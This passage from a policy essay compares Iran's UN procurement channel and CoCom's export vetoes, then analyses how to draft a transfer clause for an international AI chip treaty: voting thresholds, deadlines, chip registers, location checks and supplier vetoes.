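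The recommendation then went to the Council. Under the UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), it took effect after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it. Such a resolution needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so any permanent member could have used its veto to protect a sale that the working group had recommended.

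When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, it gave up its seat in the working group and with it the power to block a sale alone. It could still call for a vote in the UN Security Council, but to block a sale there it needed the support of eight other members and no veto from Russia, China, France or Britain. By mid-2018 the Council had approved 24 proposals, according to Iran Watch's *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*. It approved 13 more over the next six and a half years.

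Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, some transfers required only notice to the UN Security Council. A government that supplied equipment for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, had to notify the Council within ten days of the supply. For certain projects in the deal, such as the redesign of Iran's Arak reactor, it had to give notice ten days in advance.

In addition to obtaining the Council's approval, the supplying state had to meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions, including those on retransfer, and secure a right to check how Iran used the goods. For the retransfer conditions, the supplier could rely on a certificate from the Iranian authorities. This made the conditions easier to meet but left the supplier dependent on Iran's assurances.

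By December 2024, the Council's coordinator for the resolution had recorded 52 proposals from five countries, according to *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024). The Council approved 37 and did not approve 5, and governments withdrew the other 10. The average case took 50 calendar days, which is about how long it would take if the working group used its full 30 working days and the Council its full five.

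These figures exclude any sales that governments never proposed because they expected a refusal. Most of the proposals came early. Governments had submitted 16 by mid-June 2017, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, and Iran Watch counted 37 a year later.

The channel received few proposals in its later years. Kridelka's *Tenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2020) recorded 51 proposals by December 2020, so governments submitted only one more in the following four years. American sanctions had probably deterred most potential sellers. The working group still kept meeting, and by May 2025 it had met 99 times and had nothing to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

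The working group also could not review purchases that nobody submitted to it. Iran Watch cited allegations in a UN report that Iran was still buying through illicit networks in 2018. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, criticised how such cases were investigated. The country where a suspicious item had been made was supposed to tell the Council whether the item needed approval, so the inquiry depended on a government that the answer might embarrass.

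The resolution also included a process, which diplomats called "snapback", for restoring the earlier UN sanctions. A party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously breached its commitments, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one party could restore the sanctions even if all the others objected.

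In August 2020, the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran, more than two years after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. It argued that Security Council Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Most Council members replied that a country could not leave the deal and keep its rights under it, and the Council's president took no action. Drafters can avoid this dispute by specifying which rights a state loses when it withdraws.

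France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The Council voted down a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and they returned a month later. Snapback ended the provisions that had created the channel and restored older resolutions that prohibited many of the sales it had reviewed. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that snapback was valid, but they consider that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, so the channel no longer exists on either view.

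### CoCom's vetoes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and, from 1953, Japan. They restricted exports to the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders ever wrote down their agreement.

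The members kept common lists of goods they would not sell to these countries. A company that wanted to sell a listed item for civilian use applied to its own government, which could ask CoCom for an exception. Representatives met every week in Paris and had to agree unanimously to grant one. They had 18 days to decide, with an automatic two-week extension. Further weekly extensions were possible if the requesting government wanted them, so a member could delay a sale without refusing it.

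CoCom's members never settled whether a refusal was binding. In the committee's *Record of Discussion on the Revision of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959), the British delegate insisted that the decision rested "exclusively with the exporting country", and several others agreed. The American delegate did not dispute their sovereignty but warned that breaches of unanimity could endanger the whole system. The compromise text they discussed left unanimity out. In practice, governments went ahead after a refusal only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years.

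American leverage helps explain this restraint. A US law provided for cutting off aid to allies that sold forbidden goods, though Washington never did so. Trade could also give Washington leverage. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom to a West German plan to build a nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad, because the Soviet Union had not accepted IAEA inspections. West Germany, which bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing that supply, abandoned the project in 1976, officially because of a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin.

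Although CoCom required unanimity, it approved about 98 per cent of the requests it decided from 1974 to 1977. But governments could discard hopeless requests before they reached Paris, and they withdrew others later. In 1976 they withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the combined value of the 884 that CoCom approved. A refusal rate based on the number of cases would miss most of the effect of these discarded and withdrawn requests.

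### Computers and resentment

Computers were the hardest civilian goods to agree on. They had obvious military uses, but banks, factories and news agencies wanted them too. In 1977 they accounted for well over half the value of the exceptions CoCom approved. The United States pressed for the strictest controls but also submitted the most requests for exceptions, because American companies made many of the best computers.

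By the mid-1980s, CoCom's rules for computer sales depended on processing speed. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* explains that sales of machines rated at 48 million or more on CoCom's scale needed the agreement of all 15 members. Those between 28 and 48 million had a 30-day review that favoured approval if the buyer seemed suitable. BIS's performance limits for AI chips follow a similar principle.

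Such limits quickly become outdated as ordinary machines get faster. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* describes a ten-year argument over computers, which ended in the 1980s when CoCom's members agreed to stop controlling the less powerful ones. In 1991 CoCom halved its list of controlled civilian technologies, and Tech Monitor reported that Western companies would be able to sell personal computers and workstations to the Soviet Union.

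The voting rule made the list harder to keep up to date. Adding or removing an item required unanimity, so a single member could preserve a control that all the others thought pointless. The National Academies warned that governments would profess support for such controls but enforce them laxly. They suggested letting members remove items without unanimity. This would weaken a cautious member's position, but that member gets little protection from a control that most governments have stopped enforcing.

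The allies complained mainly about the United States, which objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. None of the 101 requests refused between 1974 and 1977 was American, although the United States had submitted about two-fifths of all requests. Washington may have screened its own companies' requests more carefully, but the pattern looked bad to a French or German exporter. The United States also caused most of the delays, and congressional auditors found that some of its officials did not know CoCom had deadlines.

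One computer sale shows why the allies suspected commercial motives. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, and some Europeans concluded that the United States had delayed the sale until foreign competitors lost interest. A French company eventually won the contract, which makes that explanation less convincing. The National Academies looked for evidence that the United States used the exceptions process to help its own companies and found none.

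A process that requires companies to tell their competitors' governments about planned sales will attract suspicion even if nobody abuses it. Smaller members often lacked technical experts and asked their own industry for advice on other countries' requests. A treaty body could reduce this problem by employing its own experts.

Governments that expected a refusal in CoCom could avoid the committee. Britain first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments at a high level. In 1962, the United States wanted to stop allies from selling large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. It knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO instead. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year.

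After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members of CoCom to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, which turned a consent rule into a ban for that country. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each government to decide on its own exports.

### Who had agreed, and who enforced the decision

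The states affected by these controls differed in what they had agreed to. Under an IAEA agreement, B had accepted limits on its own exports. Iran had agreed to restrictions on its imports in exchange for sanctions relief, and it had a seat in the working group. The Soviet Union and China had not agreed to CoCom's controls, and their consent wasn't needed because CoCom's members were restricting their own companies.

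A state that has agreed to a control can be asked for more information. Iran had to certify each item's use and let the supplier check that use. CoCom's members also collected statements from Soviet buyers, but could do little if a buyer didn't keep to them. An American official said that "it makes us feel good" to receive the statements, but conceded that they might have limited effect.

CoCom did not need Soviet cooperation and lasted 44 years, while the Iran channel depended on a bargain that began to break down within three. Three cases are too few to show that controls last longer without the target's agreement, and a common enemy and American pressure also held CoCom together. Still, the drafters of a treaty that relies on the restricted state's cooperation should decide in advance what rule applies when that cooperation ends. Resolution 2231 did this by providing for the earlier sanctions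 to return.

The bodies also differed in which exporters they covered. Resolution 2231 bound every UN member, including those that had not negotiated the deal. CoCom covered only its members, so a Soviet buyer could look for some of the same goods in Sweden or Switzerland, which cooperated with it informally and not always predictably.

None of the three bodies had customs officers or could prosecute a company. An exporter with Security Council approval for a sale to Iran still needed any licence its own country required, and could show national officials the Council's approval letter. CoCom depended on companies to report planned sales and on governments to submit them, which the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* called perhaps its greatest limitation. When Toshiba and Kongsberg illegally sold advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, only Japan and Norway could prosecute those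 responsible, under their own export laws.

The National Academies considered exports to third countries the weakest part of CoCom's system. Members usually licensed sales of listed goods to other Western countries, but few checked the buyers there, and only the United States required its own approval for some re-exports. The Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991) lists what CoCom then asked of non-members, including controls on re-exports and help with inspections before and after delivery. Countries that agreed could get easier access to American goods, but CoCom as a whole offered them no economic benefit and imposed no real penalty on those that refused.

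## Writing a transfer clause for an AI chip treaty

Governments have not agreed on a treaty covering AI chip transfers, but researchers have published proposals for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed, with a complete draft treaty and commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Their treaty would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and would require chips to be tracked so that inspectors can check that the limit is followed.

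### Could the treaty body refuse?

Article V of the draft requires prior consent for any transfer of AI chips, whether within a country or abroad. A state must notify the treaty's technical body at least 14 days before it moves the chips, and the body "must approve any transfer before it proceeds". For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states also coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt, and inspectors may watch. The 14 days are the minimum notice a state must give, not a deadline for the body's answer, so a transfer cannot go ahead if the body never answers.

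Under Article VI, the body should normally approve a transfer of AI chips between two parties to the treaty and normally refuse one to a country outside it. Transfers of chip-making equipment between parties carry no presumption of approval. They need the unanimous agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which must consider whether the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many years. A country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

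The Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and Article III gives each a veto over the technical body's decisions. Either could stop a chip transfer between two other parties, despite the presumption in favour of such transfers. The draft does not specify what happens if a Council member vetoes a refusal, but the chips presumably still can't move, since every transfer needs approval. The one exception to that requirement is for emergency transfers "for safety or security reasons", which a state may report afterwards. The draft does not define an emergency, so a state might be tempted to declare one if it expected a refusal.

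*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would not need a decision on each shipment. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state unless an international agency had found that state compliant with safeguards on AI development. The proposal is based on the NPT's rule on nuclear exports. If C passed the agency's review, B could sell to it without consent from A or anyone else.

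*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another option. Countries would share a list of restricted destinations, in effect requiring a licence from an international authority. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such an agreement could withstand a country's later decision to break it. They don't explain why, but one problem is that the authority can refuse only future shipments, so a country that leaves the agreement keeps the chips it has already imported.

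Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more hopeful about AI agreements in general. In their model, two rival blocs can each keep to an agreement or break it and race to build powerful AI. They find that even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep a bloc in the agreement if it values winning the race at 1.5 times the status quo and would have a 75 per cent chance of winning by breaking the agreement first. This result depends on how much worse than zero the bloc thinks a catastrophe or a defeat would be. If both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, slightly more than the value of 1 for keeping it.

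### B wants to send 2,000 chips to C

Suppose A has sold B 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and B wants to send 2,000 of them to C. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those 2,000 would cost about $60 million. Their proposed treaty would allow at most 10²⁴ operations for training a new model. At the training speed they estimate, C could exceed that limit after about six days if it ran the chips as a well-connected cluster.

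If the treaty requires only notification, B reports the shipment and sends it. The body can update its records and have inspectors count the chips when they arrive. A can object that C is likely to give the chips to a military laboratory, but A can't block the shipment.

Under passed-on assurances, before C receives the chips, it must accept the conditions that B accepted, such as declaring its data centre and admitting inspectors. A still can't reject C, but it can invoke C's promise later if C made it to A or to the treaty body.

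Under notice with a 30-day objection period, A can't stop the shipment if its intelligence service learns on day 32 that C has a smuggling problem, even if the chips are still in B's warehouse. Under prior consent, A can't stop it either if it consented on day 10, unless the clause lets it withdraw consent before delivery. A drafter should consider adding a power to stop the shipment at any time before delivery to either rule.

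Banning retransfers would leave B with 10,000 chips when it wants 8,000. C might then buy new chips from A, if A is willing to sell. The ban therefore protects A's chip companies from competition from their own used chips, which gives A a commercial reason to favour it.

B can also get around all five rules by keeping the 2,000 chips and renting them to C over the internet. Scher and colleagues would monitor what every large cluster does, whoever the customer is. They would let countries outside the treaty rent monitored chips, though they mention banning such rentals as an option. A treaty without such monitoring needs a separate rule on who may use the chips. The United States tried to narrow this gap with its November 2026 rule.

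### The drafter's choices

The clause must first define which chips it covers. The draft treaty requires states to declare any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would cost about $500,000. But its rule on transfers has no minimum, and its definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, so on a literal reading someone selling a single gaming card would need the body's approval. A minimum would avoid that, but if the clause exempted shipments of up to 16 chips, B could send C its 2,000 chips in 125 shipments. The limit should apply to the total number of chips that reach the same end user over a year or so. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because an organisation trying to gather enough of them for a large cluster would be conspicuous.

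"Transfer" needs a definition too. If a company in C buys the company in B that owns the chips, control passes to C without any shipment. A definition that covers changes of location, owner or operator would include such a purchase.

Deciding who holds the consent right is harder for chips than for nuclear items, where the supplier is usually the state that exported the item. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with Dutch machines and a Malaysian company builds into a server. If each of those governments had a consent right, a country would need four approvals to transfer the chip, so the treaty should name one supplier for each chip or give the right to a treaty body. Taiwan poses a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement with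 the IAEA and the United States under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections.

The draft treaty presumes approval for chip transfers between parties but does not list grounds for refusal. A drafter could limit these to grounds that can be checked against evidence, such as C refusing to admit inspectors, being unable to account for chips it received earlier, or declaring a data centre that lacks the electricity to run 2,000 more. A general ground such as "national security" may be easier to negotiate but lets A refuse for almost any reason. If A insists on it, the clause could at least require written reasons and rule out commercial ones.

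A deadline matters more for chips than for nuclear fuel. If a chip has a useful life of four years, a six-month wait uses up an eighth of it, whereas fresh fuel should be about as useful after the wait as before. A 30-day limit would be close to the 25 days in the US notice procedure for less sensitive chips. The clause should count the days from when the application is complete and allow only one extension, so that officials can't keep postponing the decision by asking for more information.

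If the deadline passes without an answer, silence could count as approval when C is a party and its latest inspection found no problems, and as refusal when C is outside the treaty or has chips missing. A mislaid file would then block only the transfers that pose the most risk.

The draft treaty has a procedure for disputes but no specific appeal against a refused transfer. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, it can go to the Executive Council. But the Council acts only by consensus, so if the United States had vetoed B's shipment, it could also block a decision in B's favour. An independent panel would be a better place to appeal, even if it could decide only whether the refusal rested on a permitted ground.

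The last choice is what happens if B ships without approval. Under the draft, the Council can demand extra monitoring, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These measures also need consensus, so each Council member could block them to protect itself or its friends. For an ordinary breach, a drafter could add a smaller, automatic penalty, such as halting new chip shipments to B until it has returned or accounted for the 2,000 chips. This would hurt chip buyers more than it would have hurt Norway's heavy-water customers because, as Belfield argues, companies can't stay competitive with a stockpile of old chips.

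### How many votes should it take to block a shipment?

Suppose a nine-member body decides on transfer requests under the treaty, and each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to any request. If one objection is enough to block a request, the chance that it passes is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, so the body blocks about 61 per cent of requests. If blocking takes five objections, the body blocks about 0.09 per cent.

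These figures assume that a member who stays silent has not objected. If each request needs approvals instead, silence counts against B, and the body blocks far more requests even though members are no more likely to object. For example, each member might approve with probability 0.7, object with probability 0.1 and fail to answer in time with probability 0.2. If five approvals are enough, the body blocks about 10 per cent of requests, more than a hundred times as many as when blocking took five objections. If all nine members must approve, it blocks 96 per cent.

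Real votes are not independent, though, because members see the same intelligence about C, allies vote together, and governments trade favours. Suppose, for example, that one request in ten looks suspicious, and that each member objects to a suspicious request with probability 0.82 and to an ordinary one with probability 0.02. On average, a member still objects to one request in ten.

| Objections needed to block | Blocked if members object independently | Blocked if members react to the same evidence |
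|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% |
| 2 | 23% | 11% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 9.9% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 1.7% |

When members react to the same evidence, it matters much less whether blocking a request takes one objection or five. A majority rule now stops nearly all suspicious requests. A single-member veto does too, but it also blocks about one in six ordinary requests. Requiring two objections would reduce that to roughly one in 75 and still stop almost all suspicious requests. A threshold of two or three is therefore attractive, at least if members judge requests honestly.

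Five allies could approve each other's shipments regardless of the evidence, and a rule that requires five objections would then never block one. A single strict member can have the opposite effect, as the United States did in CoCom. If any member can veto a shipment, the strictest member's objection rate matters far more than the average.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar choice for a group of states that would have to update rules built into the chips themselves. If every state must approve a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant state decides how strict the system is. If a large majority is enough, the others could combine against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for that reason. In a transfer clause, however, a veto lets the most cautious state block the transfer. Drafters therefore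 need to check what happens when a vote fails before they copy a voting rule from another treaty.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The best argument for borrowing from nuclear practice is that few companies can make advanced chips. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of lithography machine critical to producing them. A few governments could therefore impose a common clause on most new chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

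The nuclear comparison is weaker after the first sale. Reactor fuel normally goes from a factory to a known power station. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly, while others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips. Belfield suggests making the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give every seller a reason to check its buyer and report the sale.

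Fuel becomes more sensitive with use, whereas a chip loses commercial value as newer models appear. B may want to sell all 10,000 of its chips after three or four years, so retransfer requests could arrive in waves whenever a new generation comes out. A consent right that expired with the chips' commercial life could end too soon, unless the treaty also slowed research into better training methods, as the draft tries to do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 18,000 chips today would need only 2,000 of the same chips in two years.

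Chips also lack an accounting system like the one for obligated nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on someone being able to check how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries and keep banned users off cloud services, but don't provide any of these abilities themselves. In one respect, chips should be easier to track than uranium, because they are separate objects that can carry unique identifiers. A's conditions can therefore follow particular chips without the bookkeeping rules that nuclear plants need for mixed material. But the models that C trains on the chips are files, so C can copy one and send it abroad without leaving a gap in any inventory, which it could not do with plutonium.

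### What registers and location checks could supply

Before deciding on B's request, the body would want to know how many chips C already has and whether C can account for them. A register could provide the starting figures. Belfield thinks a basic one could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible and estimate it would take less than a year to set up.

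Under the draft treaty, each state would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its large clusters, and update the list at least every 90 days. In 90 days, C's 2,000 chips could complete about 15 training runs at the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues would cover the time between updates with continuous monitoring inside data centres. A treaty that relied on the list alone would need much more frequent updates, and the list would still contain only what C had reported.

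Inspectors can check in person, but they need to examine more than labels. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works.

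They also propose a cheaper check, in which an authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This method is much better at finding large diversions than small ones. If C had diverted 200 of its 2,000 chips, a request for 20 would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, but the chance would be only about 10 per cent if C had diverted 10.

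Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips a year, which would be nine out of 2,000. But at that rate, 20 requests a year would more than triple the number of chips C had to remove. An authority might save the larger samples for owners it already suspects. A treaty body would also need its own collection points, since many countries would not want to hand chips to an American embassy.

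Chips can also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a coded message that only the right chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is working on its own. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks for exported advanced chips.

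These checks don't work on chips in a crate or a warehouse, so they can't track B's shipment to C. They would show only whether the chips later appeared at the agreed site. An owner could also mislead them by manipulating network delays, taking over one of the trusted servers or extracting the secret key that identifies a chip. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could be ready in about a year and would be useful if they made smuggling more expensive. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years for checks meant to catch governments, which have far greater resources than smugglers. A drafter should decide which opponent the treaty needs to catch before relying on either estimate.

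Some chips will go missing for innocent reasons, and a government could exploit this. C could report that 50 of the 2,000 chips disappeared in transit, and nobody could prove otherwise. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". The draft treaty partly addresses it by counting broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Aarne and Petrie suggest building chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. The authorities could then refuse to renew the licences of the missing 50, so C would gain less by hiding them.

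### Would a supplier's veto entrench its power?

If A could refuse every retransfer, it could slow down a rival's AI industry or demand political favours in return for approval. Digital licences would give A even more power, because it could threaten to switch off chips B already has. Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement might be criticised, as the NPT has been, for unfairly dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. The draft treaty would also make it harder for B to stop depending on A, because it restricts research into better chips and ways of making them. The restriction applies to A as well, but A would be ahead when it took effect.

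Belfield replies that American chip controls already affect buyers worldwide, have bipartisan support and will probably continue with or without a treaty. An agreement, Belfield argues, would at least let excluded countries gain access by meeting known standards. Scher and colleagues similarly defend the special position of the United States and China by arguing that it reflects where power over AI already lies and that no agreement would work without them.

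This reply is persuasive for countries that already need American licences. They would exchange rules that Washington can change at any time for rules with a deadline, limited grounds for refusal and perhaps a right of appeal. It is less persuasive for a country such as Germany, which can import most chips without a licence and would be accepting a new veto. A treaty is also harder to reverse than a national policy, which may change after an election.

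Drafters could weaken the veto without removing it. A's objection might lapse unless another member of the treaty body supported it, or the veto might expire after five years unless the parties renewed it. For digital licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that renewal by any one of several major states could keep a chip running, so no single state could switch it off.

A may see little reason to accept such limits when it can already restrict chips under its own law. The treaty would have to provide something A's own law can't, such as inspectors inside C's data centres or a promise from rival suppliers to apply the same rules to their chips.
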